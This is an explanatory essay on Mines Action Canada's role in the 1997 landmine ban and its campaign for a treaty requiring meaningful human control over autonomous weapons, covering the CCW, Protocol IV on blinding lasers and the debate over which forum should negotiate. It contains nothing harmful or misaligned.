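# Mines Action Canada and the case for a standalone treaty on autonomous weapons

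## Mines Action Canada and the making of the 1997 landmine treaty

Mines Action Canada is a disarmament organisation in Ottawa. It began in late 1994 as a coalition of Canadian aid agencies, churches and other groups that wanted a worldwide ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Its early members included Oxfam Canada, World Vision and the Anglican Church of Canada. The work later spread to other weapons. Paul Hannon, who became executive director in 1998, recounts in *The Legacy of the Fight to Ban Landmines and Cluster Munitions* how colleagues persuaded him that unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions in effect created new minefields. The organisation co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, launched in 2003, and also campaigns on nuclear weapons and the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. In 2012 it founded the Campaign to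 Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, with six other organisations, according to the staff biographies in Mines Action Canada's *Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan*.

Campaigners call autonomous weapon systems "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Mines Action Canada wants a binding treaty on them, and its model for getting one is the negotiation of the 1997 landmine ban.

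### The convention that could not ban mines

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the treaty's two parts. A framework convention contains the general provisions and allows the parties to negotiate new protocols. Five annexed protocols each prohibit or restrict a particular type of weapon, including mines and booby-traps (Protocol II) and blinding lasers (Protocol IV). The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, where they can decide on new work.

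Parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins, 1998), a history by a member of Mines Action Canada's steering committee, observed that this allowed "any single recalcitrant state" to limit what all the others could achieve. The rule also applies to procedure. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual CCW meeting only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, so the meeting went ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Two years later the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

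Efforts to ban landmines had met the same obstacle thirty years before. The first Review Conference of the CCW opened in Vienna in September 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996. By then more than 40 states supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* counts another 57 that wanted only limits. The conference amended Protocol II to tighten the rules on mines but did not ban them. The amended protocol defined anti-personnel mines as only those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* (1997) warned that manufacturers might sell dual-purpose devices and claim that their primary purpose was something else.

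Maslen and Herby (1998), who were members of the Red Cross delegation to the later treaty talks, recalled in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that many diplomats considered the amended protocol the strictest agreement then possible. The Canadian delegation disagreed, and as the conference closed, it announced that Canada would host a meeting later that year for states that favoured a ban.

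### Pressure on the Canadian government

A year earlier Canada would have been an unlikely host. Its defence minister, David Collenette, considered mines an important part of Canadian military doctrine. In an April 1995 letter he blamed the humanitarian problem on "irresponsible and indiscriminate use". By that summer Mines Action Canada, like the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), was arguing that the weapon itself was at fault. A soldier or a child can set off a mine, so it is indiscriminate however carefully an army lays it, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. Better rules might be enough if the problem were misuse, but they could not fix a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature.

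The coalition, which had a part-time coordinator, Celina Tuttle, wanted Canada to call for a total ban on mines, stop producing and exporting them at once, and pay for more clearance abroad. It sent information packs to every member of parliament. In September 1995 it made public an internal defence department document that described an exemption from the American moratorium on mine exports as Canada's only really important goal on transfers. The public also wrote so many letters that the foreign ministry ranked landmines among the three subjects of most concern to Canadians, according to Science for Peace's *The Mines Action Coalition* (1996).

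The foreign ministry was divided, but some officials were ready to listen. André Ouellet, the foreign minister, was troubled that Canada was paying to clear mines while armies laid new ones. In 1995 he said it was his "personal view" that mines should be banned everywhere. Robert Lawson, an official in his ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, which flooded the minister's office with messages congratulating him on Canada's new policy. Canada had no such policy yet, but the messages made his remark harder to take back. On 17 January 1996 the two ministers announced a moratorium on the production, export and operational use of anti-personnel mines. Mines Action Canada was unimpressed. Its leaders later wrote that the moratorium banned mines "unless needed" and left the stockpiles alone.

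Collins had an interest in how much credit the coalition received, but he relied on the political scientist Brian Tomlin, who had studied the decision from inside the ministries. Tomlin concluded that Ouellet saw the polls, the mail and the organised lobbying, "led by MAC", as all pointing towards a ban. Luck also helped, because the UN had wrongly listed Canada as having a moratorium on mine exports, and Ouellet used the mistake to press Collenette for a real one.

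### An invitation with a date

The meeting of pro-ban states opened in Ottawa on 3 October 1996. Fifty states, including the United States, Britain and France, took part in full, and 24 more, including Russia, India and Pakistan, sent observers. The participants agreed on a declaration that called for the "earliest possible conclusion" of a binding ban but set no date.

In his closing speech on 5 October, Lloyd Axworthy, who had succeeded Ouellet as foreign minister, invited every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Jody Williams, who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the worldwide coalition to which Mines Action Canada belonged, remembered a "look of shock" on the faces of many government representatives. She added that Canada had been willing to sign with one other country or with ten (House of Commons of Canada, *FAIT Committee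 Meeting*, 1997). The government told Parliament that the deadline would preserve the movement's momentum (openparliament.ca, 1996). The United States had joined the pledge to ban mines but would not accept a formal deadline, according to a summary of a talk at the Wilson Center.

Axworthy's announcement surprised the campaigners too. The political scientist Maxwell Cameron, whom Collins quotes, found little evidence that pressure from non-governmental organisations had led to it, and called it one of the few moments when an official was "out in front" of them. Mines Action Canada had helped to build the public support that allowed Axworthy to take such a risk, but the decision was his.

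A small group of like-minded governments then took up the work. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, the treaty's official history, names Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland as this core group. Austria was circulating a draft text by November 1996. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban; no state voted against the resolution and ten abstained. States still disagreed about where to negotiate the ban. All five permanent members of the Security Council opposed reaching it through the core group's effort, which became known as the Ottawa Process. Several of them preferred the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body of about 60 members that also works by consensus.

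The core group went ahead regardless. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries sent delegates to Bonn in April to discuss verification. Some wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties. Others thought a humanitarian treaty mainly needed a clear prohibition, and the ICRC pointed out that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification provisions. (The final text requires reports from each party and allows fact-finding missions.) In Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration that sent the draft to a negotiating conference in Oslo.

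### Oslo

Norway, the host, had drawn up the rules of procedure, which included two important rules on voting. Delegates had to seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach it, and only states that had formally supported the Brussels Declaration could vote. Everyone else, including the ICRC and the campaign, attended as an observer. The participants adopted the rules by consensus on the opening day, 1 September 1997, according to the official report in ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997).

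The conference never held a vote, according to its chairman, the South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, cited in Velin's (1997) coverage, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*. Selebi and his deputies instead judged where most delegations stood and moved on. The possibility of a two-thirds vote still put pressure on delegations, most of all the United States, which had decided only in August to take part in full. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea and to keep an anti-tank system that included anti-personnel mines. It also wanted to be free to leave the treaty if attacked, or else a long deferral that would have much the same effect. Australia, Germany and Spain would accept some of this. But African states, several of them badly mined, made up about a third of the participants and wanted no exceptions, which left the American proposals short of two-thirds.

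Mines Action Canada's chair, Valerie Warmington, sat on the official Canadian delegation. Australia, Austria and the Netherlands also included campaigners in their delegations, an arrangement Velin called extremely unusual in arms control. The coalition was still willing to challenge the government. When a foreign ministry official said at a meeting in July that he could "perhaps" understand an exception for Korea, Tuttle replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" The coalition alerted its members to possible efforts to gut the treaty.

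On 16 September the United States asked for a 24-hour suspension to look for support, and Canada backed the request. The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Clinton late at night to suggest that he drop every demand except a long deferral period. Warmington told her colleagues in Ottawa what was happening in Oslo, and that day Mines Action Canada issued a press release under a headline accusing Canada of "selling out" a humanitarian treaty to American policy. The coalition said that a nine-year deferral was not an urgent response to a humanitarian crisis, and that nothing prevented the United States from signing later if it was not ready to join yet.

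The next day the American delegation announced that it had not found the support it needed, as RFE/RL (1997) reported from Oslo, and the conference agreed on the text without exceptions. Collins takes the episode as proof that campaigners could work inside a government delegation and keep their independence, and the press release is clear evidence of that. It is much weaker evidence that they changed the outcome, because the American proposals were already short of votes and Canada had only one vote.

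Delegates formally adopted the treaty on 18 September. It bans its parties from ever using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, and requires them to destroy the mines they have. On 3 and 4 December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech, 122 states signed it in Ottawa (counts vary by one either way), but the United States, Russia and China did not. Mines Action Canada had wanted an empty seat at the signing table to show that the absent states could still join, but the foreign ministry refused. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification.

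### Why the process worked

The humanitarian argument won sympathy and also changed which facts counted. Williams told Canadian members of parliament that the campaign had never disputed that mines were useful, but that their long-term harm to civilians outweighed their usefulness. A study that the ICRC had commissioned from military experts came to a similar view in March 1996, finding that anti-personnel mines had not played a major role in deciding the victor in any of 26 conflicts since 1940. Once the debate was about weighing harm against modest military value, aid workers, survivors and letter-writers had as much to contribute as generals, and a foreign minister had grounds to overrule the defence department.

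Public pressure in turn gave the campaign a government willing to sponsor a negotiation. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch told the same parliamentary committee that the treaty would not have happened if Canada had not issued the challenge and then spent "a tremendous amount of diplomatic capital" on it. A sponsor could also set the conditions for taking part. States had to endorse a ban before they could negotiate one, so the delegates in Oslo argued about definitions and deadlines rather than whether to have a ban.

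The American case shows that self-selection alone would not have been enough. The United States met the entry condition and joined the talks, but still wanted exceptions. Under the CCW's consensus rule it could have held up the text until it got them, but in Oslo it needed support from other states and did not have enough.

The most heavily armed states may stay out of a treaty negotiated this way, and it does not bind states that have not joined. Supporters of the Ottawa Process relied on stigma to reach them. If enough countries treat a weapon as illegitimate, they argued, using or selling it becomes harder even for those that never signed. Mines Action Canada described this effect in 2021, when the treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force. It said that after a prohibition, investment in production declines, the weapons "become stigmatized", and eliminating them becomes easier. There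 were early signs of this with mines. In 1998 Russia halted production of most of its models, and the United States said it would work towards signing by 2006, although it never signed.

Mines Action Canada's website states that Canada "invented the idea of humanitarian disarmament in 1996", meaning an approach that centres negotiations on a weapon's effect on people and includes civil society, particularly those most affected, in the talks. Its elements predate 1996. Six organisations, none of them Canadian, started the international campaign in 1992. Belgium passed a law against mines in March 1995, and Australia put a campaigner on its delegation to the CCW talks that same year. Maslen and Herby saw the absence of a consensus rule as a return to the traditional way of making the laws of war. In 1996 Canada added a deadline and a readiness to meet it without the major powers.

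## What Mines Action Canada wants a treaty to do, and why

Anti-personnel mines had killed and maimed civilians for decades before most states agreed to ban them. At the public launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, Paul Hannon said the lesson of the landmine ban was not to "wait until there is a global crisis". The launch statement, which appears in Mines Action Canada's *Humanitarian Disarmament*, called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The campaigners' main arguments were that a machine would lack the judgement the laws of war require, that nobody would clearly be responsible for what it did, that rival states might race to build such weapons, and that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Mines Action Canada has kept most of these arguments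 but changed what it asks a treaty to do.

### Meaningful human control

Under meaningful human control, a person always makes the decision to use force. Michael Binnington, then a research associate at the organisation, explained the idea in a 2015 guest post that appears in Mines Action Canada's *2016* (2016), a page of its campaign blog. He sorted weapons by the operator's place in the decision:

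- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only when an operator decides that it should.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon chooses targets and attacks them without any human control.

The campaign wanted to ban weapons that leave the human out of the loop. Binnington was also uneasy about leaving an operator only on the loop, who might not have enough time to assess the weapon's information. According to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018), the roboticist Noel Sharkey made a similar point at an event during that year's Geneva talks, warning that people with only a short time to veto an attack risk accepting whatever evidence is already in front of them.

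An operator in the loop can have the same problem. In April 2024 Erin Hunt, who had succeeded Hannon as executive director the year before, wrote about Lavender, an Israeli system that used AI to list people in Gaza as targets. Hunt said Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people still chose whom to attack from the list and used ordinary weapons to do it. But she thought it reduced meaningful human control, and she recalled that campaigners had long warned of operators with only seconds to confirm a target. What operators know and how long they have to think therefore matter more than their presence in the loop. The proposed treaty's rules for weapons that select their own targets would not cover software like Lavender, which advises people whom to bomb, although Mines Action Canada noted that states might decide to include it.

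### From a ban to a three-part treaty

In 2016 the organisation was still asking for a pre-emptive ban. In 2020 Hannon presented a more detailed plan by video link from Ottawa to the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body in which states discuss autonomous weapons. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) dates his speech to 25 September.

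Mines Action Canada proposed a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would ban types of weapons that select and attack their own targets if they raise "fundamental moral or legal problems". For all other weapons that select and attack their own targets, it would impose positive obligations, meaning steps that states must take to keep the weapons under human control.

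Hannon's outline did not specify which weapons were unacceptable by nature. Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020), a report on the same meeting, mentions recommendations to prohibit weapons that target people or rely on machine learning. The ICRC's later *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for the Review Conference of November 2026, is more specific. It proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. Under such rules a ship could probably keep a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, but an army could not release a drone to hunt for enemy soldiers. The ICRC says its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". Mines Action Canada seems to take much the same position. In May 2025 it wrote, "We cannot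 allow autonomous weapons to target people."

The change was gradual. In the 2020 speech Hannon still spoke of "the chance to negotiate a pre-emptive ban". The organisation's March 2023 petition asked Canada to prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and to regulate the others. By May 2025 the organisation was warning that armed forces were already testing and using technologies with "concerning levels of autonomy", so a ban could hardly pre-empt them. The newer plan also closes a loophole, because a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons would not affect a weapon whose operator had two seconds to press a veto button, but a general duty of human control would. Negotiators would have to agree, however, on how much control is enough.

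### Blinding lasers and the case for acting early

Mines Action Canada's main precedent is Protocol IV of the CCW, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions*, which the organisation gave to delegates in May 2014, describes the protocol's history. Sweden raised the subject in the mid-1970s but found little support. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. In 1993 France asked for a Review Conference to deal with landmines, which gave Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC an opening to propose a protocol on lasers as well.

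A few major military powers resisted. The United States worried that a ban might restrict other lasers, such as those that guide weapons to their targets. Sweden and its allies therefore agreed to cover only lasers used against people, and many of the major powers then accepted the ban. A working group met formally four times, and the conference agreed on the text on 13 October 1995. Mines Action Canada credited the protocol with halting American and Chinese work on such weapons and said nobody had used them in any conflict. Mines Action Canada (2018) reminded a later meeting that all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the protocol.

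The same Review Conference, with the same parties and consensus rule, failed to ban landmines. Armies had stockpiled mines and planned around them for decades, while blinding lasers were only just emerging. The comparison supports Hannon's view that a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it. The laser ban also shows that the CCW can prohibit a weapon, a point Mines Action Canada stressed in 2014.

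Opponents of an early ban reply that nobody knows how the technology will develop, so a ban might rule out something useful. Binnington answered that armies and industry still use lasers for other purposes, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention has not prevented countries from having chemical industries. Both examples are fair, but armies could give up blinding people and keep almost every other use of lasers, whereas autonomy could be useful in many kinds of weapon. If negotiators did as Sweden did and narrowed a treaty until the major powers accepted it, they might leave out the weapons that worry campaigners most.

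The argument has also weakened over time. In April 2016, Hannon spoke of acting "before a weapon causes a humanitarian catastrophe" (Mines Action Canada, 2016). Ten years later, the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". It still cites Protocol IV, but as a ban adopted before the use of a weapon became widespread. States can still limit the spread of autonomous weapons, though it is too late to act before their first use.

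### The charge of vagueness

Critics say that "meaningful human control" is not a legal standard, or is too vague to become one. Binnington thought this missed the point, because states that applied only strict legal tests might approve killer robots wherever civilians seemed safe, such as in outer space, and it would then be hard to stop their use elsewhere. His argument explains why campaigners want a moral principle in the treaty, but it gives commanders no guidance on how much information or time an operator must have.

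Hannon gave a better answer in 2020, pointing out that Protocol IV does not define "laser weapon" and that this neither prevented the negotiations nor made the protocol ineffective. States could likewise agree on rules for autonomous weapons without first settling a technical definition of autonomy, a question that had taken up much of their time in Geneva.

The comparison with Protocol IV is limited, however. The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and its drafters could leave the device undefined because they defined permanent blindness exactly. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to define human control just as exactly, but the meaning of that term is disputed. Stop Killer Robots conceded in 2020 that states still had to determine "the type and extent of human control" they would require.

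### Why national weapons reviews are not enough

Some governments consider new law unnecessary because Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. At the 2016 Review Conference, Mines Action Canada supported stricter and more open reviews but said they would not solve the problem of autonomous weapons. States are not obliged to review weapons for policing, border control or crowd control. They also cannot use a review to decide whether a machine that kills without meaningful human control is acceptable to "the public conscience".

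A year later Hunt, then the organisation's programme coordinator, asked how a review could detect bias in a system's training data, and how it could ensure that the system obeyed the law if it kept learning afterwards, according to Mines Action Canada. States could address the problem of continued learning by forbidding a weapon to learn in the field, or by reviewing it again after every update. Bias is harder to rule out, but better testing could reduce it.

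The moral objection is stronger, because a review applies existing law, and the campaigners complain that existing law does not forbid the practice. In 2016 Hannon cited as precedent three treaties from the previous twenty years. Each had banned a weapon that the general laws of war already covered, because states thought a specific ban would protect civilians better. A CCW protocol would not obviously cover policing either, because the CCW applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

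### Who is responsible

At the launch in 2013, the campaigners asked who would answer for an unlawful killing by a robot. It might be the commander, the programmer or the maker of one of many components. Human Rights Watch (2018), an ally in the campaign, said it would be "legally difficult and often unfair" to blame a person for a robot's unforeseeable actions. The campaigners argued that if nobody could be punished, victims would get no justice and those involved would have less reason to be careful.

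A government could reply that the commander who launches a weapon is responsible for it, whatever it contains. The text that states have been drafting in Geneva takes this position, providing that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes that clause, which would stop a commander from simply blaming the software. But criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended, so a court might still acquit a commander who had good reason to trust a weapon that then behaved unexpectedly.

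More reliable AI would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't settle who was to blame when they still happened. Positive obligations might help more, because a commander who used a weapon outside its permitted area or time limit would have broken a rule that a court could apply.

### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

The most serious objection is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. In September 2020 the American delegation told the Group of Governmental Experts that these technologies could help armies comply with the laws of war, and that taking such opportunities could be as important as reducing risks (*Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2020). Machines do not get tired or angry, and they do not need to fire first to save themselves.

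In 2015 Mines Action Canada replied mainly that machines were not good enough. Hannon told the CCW that no algorithm could replicate how soldiers combine training, experience and morality with their knowledge of a situation. Andrew Luth, another research associate, argued in a guest post that people were far better at recognising objects and reading body language. He thought machines would probably need decades to come close to a soldier's eyesight, if they ever did. He also described robots as specialised machines that fail when something unexpected happens, and recalled that IBM's Watson had beaten two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

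This part of the case has weakened because computers now match or surpass people at many kinds of visual recognition, and general-purpose AI systems handle a wide range of problems that nobody specifically programmed them to solve. Judging whether a frightened man at a checkpoint is a threat is still much harder than labelling a photograph, but a campaign that relies on machines being incompetent will become less persuasive as they improve.

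Hannon's 2016 argument about predictability is more durable. He said factory robots work well because factories are predictable, and driverless cars take longer to develop because roads are less predictable. Combat is the least predictable setting. An enemy will also try to deceive the weapon, and Sharkey warned in 2013 that opponents could hack, jam or spoof it. Better AI would help, but the enemy's methods would improve too.

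The ICRC answers claims of greater precision by pointing to recent wars, in which advanced technology has brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. This is good reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it is weaker evidence about the technology itself, because commanders decide how much harm to civilians they will accept. Hunt made that point about Gaza, blaming the deaths on choices by the Israeli military.

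Other arguments do not depend on machines being inaccurate. Luth wrote that cheap, replaceable robots would make governments readier to go to war, and better robots would only add to the temptation. He also argued that an army could keep its soldiers safe with remote-controlled weapons and still have a person approve each attack. (That works only while the operator has a radio link and enough time, and armies want autonomy partly for situations where they have neither.)

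The moral argument depends less on accuracy than the other arguments do. In 2016 Hannon asked delegates whether they wanted to live in a world where machines could decide to take a life. Someone who objects to that in principle will object just as much to a machine that never misses. But if autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, supporters of a ban would have to argue that keeping the decision with humans is worth some additional deaths, or that making war easier would kill more people than greater accuracy would save. The landmine campaign never had to make either argument, because nobody claimed that mines protected civilians.

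### Engineers and petitions

Some delegates feared that a ban would hold back civilian robotics. Hannon replied in April 2016 that a robotics executive had told him a system that makes a "kill or not kill" decision has no other application. Governments could ban that function without restricting work on sensors, communications and encryption. He was probably right that a ban would hinder little research. Yet if the components of an autonomous weapon remain legal and common, a state can assemble one quickly, and inspectors would have trouble detecting it.

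The organisation also told delegates in a 2015 memo that killer robots could damage public trust in all robotics. Many people in the field agreed that a ban was in their interest. More than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies called for one in 2017, and over 200 Canadian AI experts wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau that November asking Canada to lead. Mines Action Canada quoted Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa, who said that scientists and business leaders do not often ask for prohibitions on innovation.

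Public petitions have attracted less support. Mines Action Canada's online petition, *Keep Killer Robots Fiction*, had 413 signatures against a goal of 1,000. The organisation chose paper for the 2023 petition because a member of parliament can present a paper petition again each time 25 more people sign it, but can present an electronic one only once. Elizabeth May, the member for Saanich–Gulf Islands, sponsored it. She presented a petition on autonomous weapons to the House of Commons on 4 October 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023).

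The organisation has also worked with engineering students at the University of Ottawa, in an introductory design course where teams solve problems for a client. From January to April 2025 the students converted commercial "Battle Bots", which shoot pellets from a turret, to peaceful uses. They then wrote manifestos from the robot's point of view, and Hunt read from these in Geneva that September. One team wrote that designing machines to hurt people makes us "comfortable with harm". Another wrote that with autonomous weapons "no one is there to claim accountability".

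Hunt said that the students unanimously opposed autonomous weapons and wanted clear legal guidelines as they began their careers. Their statements show the views of some people who may one day be asked to build such systems, but not how common those views are among engineers. The client was a campaign group that had chosen a problem highlighting the dangers, and its director selected the quotations.

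### What the organisation says about forum

Mines Action Canada first sought a treaty within the CCW. In April 2016 Hannon asked the parties for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons. By September 2020 he was asking for a binding instrument "either here or elsewhere". That week the wider campaign was more definite, saying that states would need another forum if the Review Conference of December 2021 did not launch negotiations. On the day Hannon spoke, *Building towards a common solution* (2020), by the British group Article 36, acknowledged that the CCW had no consensus to negotiate a treaty.

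Mines Action Canada's *Pages tagged "Killer Robots"* lists Hunt's post "Still Lost in the Diplomatic Woods", published on 14 December 2021, the same month as that Review Conference. In March 2023 she wrote to Canadian supporters that the structure of the CCW "allows for just one state to block all progress". The petition she was launching asked Canada to take a leading role in negotiations under the UN General Assembly "or another inclusive multilateral forum".

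That is the organisation's clearest call to negotiate outside the CCW, and it was addressed to Canadians. When Hunt spoke to the CCW parties in September 2025, she agreed with a group of 42 states that it was time to begin negotiations. But Mines Action Canada told the parties that the choice between "the CCW or another body" was "for you the states to decide".

Even the 2023 petition did not ask for a second Ottawa Process. At the landmine negotiations in Oslo, only states that had already endorsed a ban could vote, whereas every UN member can take part in the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Mines Action Canada has openly objected to the veto, but it has not asked for opponents to be left out. In March 2026, the newest item on its list of killer-robot posts was still its September 2025 speech. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules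 on AI weapons*, that the next Review Conference ended in November 2026 with Russia refusing to accept the word "negotiate".

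## Whether to negotiate inside or outside the CCW

Human Rights Watch has been much more willing than Mines Action Canada to choose a forum. Its *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, urged governments to stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Some governments that want a treaty would rather keep the talks in the CCW, where the major military powers already take part. Two of those powers, Russia and the United States, see little need for new law in any forum.

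### The case for leaving

By 2022 the CCW parties had been discussing autonomous weapons for eight years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Review Conference of December 2016 established the Group of Governmental Experts (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). At the next Review Conference, in December 2021, most parties wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States were among those opposed. The experts received a mandate only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

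In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda for the experts' five-day meeting, saying that sanctions prevented its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two days and forced the group to spend the other three in informal sessions. In July, Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, but the chair let them continue.

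Human Rights Watch faulted the CCW because its parties had no common purpose, decided by consensus, set no deadlines and let a few states obstruct civil society. It also argued that although consensus gives every party the same veto in theory, major powers can use it without hesitation, while smaller countries risk alienating allies they depend on.

The report's alternative drew on the landmine ban and two later treaties. In 2006, months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, a CCW Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate on them. Norway announced its own process on the conference's last day. In February 2007, forty-six states meeting in Oslo endorsed a declaration that set a deadline of the end of 2008. A core group wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference. It avoided the UN practice of keeping every delegation's preferred wording in square brackets,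 which prolongs debate.

States could negotiate at the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, only if they first committed to a treaty on the basis of the existing draft. Delegates could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and the president could put the whole treaty to a vote, but 107 states adopted it by acclamation, 15 months after the Oslo meeting.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated through the UN General Assembly. In 2015, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, who also work by consensus, had failed to agree on a final declaration. The Assembly then voted to set up a working group, with 138 states in favour, and in 2016 it voted to convene a negotiating conference, with 123 in favour. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. The talks took only four weeks, and delegates adopted the treaty under a two-thirds rule. The Netherlands voted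 against the final text and one state abstained, so a consensus rule would have prevented its adoption.

Human Rights Watch would accept either route, but campaigners had less access in the General Assembly process. They took part in the cluster munition talks on almost equal terms with governments, whereas in the 2017 General Assembly talks they and the ICRC were outside the room when delegates settled the final text.

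Some governments worry that a treaty negotiated outside the UN would carry less authority. Human Rights Watch responded that in 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties, while the CCW had 126. The cluster munitions convention is a less convincing example because it had only 110, although some of the CCW's protocols had fewer. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that negotiating a treaty elsewhere need not end the CCW talks in Geneva. In 2019 the CCW parties called the convention "an appropriate framework" for dealing with autonomous weapons, which does not rule out others.

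### The case for staying

Several governments defended the CCW at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for that year's Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the session, India valued a forum that brings major military powers together with a wider membership, and warned against parallel sets of rules. South Korea said rules would be practical and effective only if all the major states helped write them, and Japan made a similar point.

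South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, but it too cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because dividing them among several forums could deepen disagreements. Its view matters particularly because an independent process on autonomous weapons would need governments willing to negotiate without the major powers. South Africa has shown that willingness as a member of the core groups behind both the landmine and nuclear ban treaties.

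Supporters of the CCW could also point to an agreed text. In 2023 the parties asked the group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the laws of war. They also cover risk reduction and responsibility for what the weapons do. The United States praised the paragraphs on human control. A conference of like-minded states could have written stronger paragraphs, but probably without American or Russian agreement.

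The major powers accepted the text partly because they had weakened it. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs. Panama regretted losing practical guidance on how people should exercise control, and noted that the elements are not binding.

### The case against new law

Russia also told the September meeting that the CCW was the best forum, but it wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions". It argued that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It said that human control helps ensure that a weapon complies with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. In July 2022 it had told the experts that such weapons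 cannot "panic" as people do, and Cuba replied that panic might be a good thing.

At the preparatory meeting, the United States asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It did not argue against a treaty. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they meet their obligations. In 2022 it had led a group of six states that suggested non-binding "principles and best practices". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, describes American policy as largely leaving controls to individual states.

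States can revise non-binding guidance as the technology changes, and armies can apply it without waiting for ratification. Military lawyers who helped to write it may take it more seriously than a prohibition their government rejected. But guidance on existing law works only if states agree on what the law requires, and Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each government defines control for itself, one army may require an officer to approve every target while another requires only that an officer switch the weapon on.

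### Agreement short of a ban

States already agree on more than a choice between a ban and nothing would suggest. France told the preparatory meeting that the September elements confirmed a double approach, with prohibitions for some systems and regulations for others. Mines Action Canada's proposed treaty has the same basic structure, although its prohibitions would go further. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. States could therefore put the agreed parts into practice while still debating the rest.

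Human Rights Watch objected in 2022 that non-binding documents would legitimise autonomous weapons as long as armies followed the guidelines. A government could indeed cite its good practice as a reason not to accept a treaty. But the history of landmines suggests that this risk is manageable, because the CCW's stricter mine rules of May 1996 did not prevent a full ban 16 months later.

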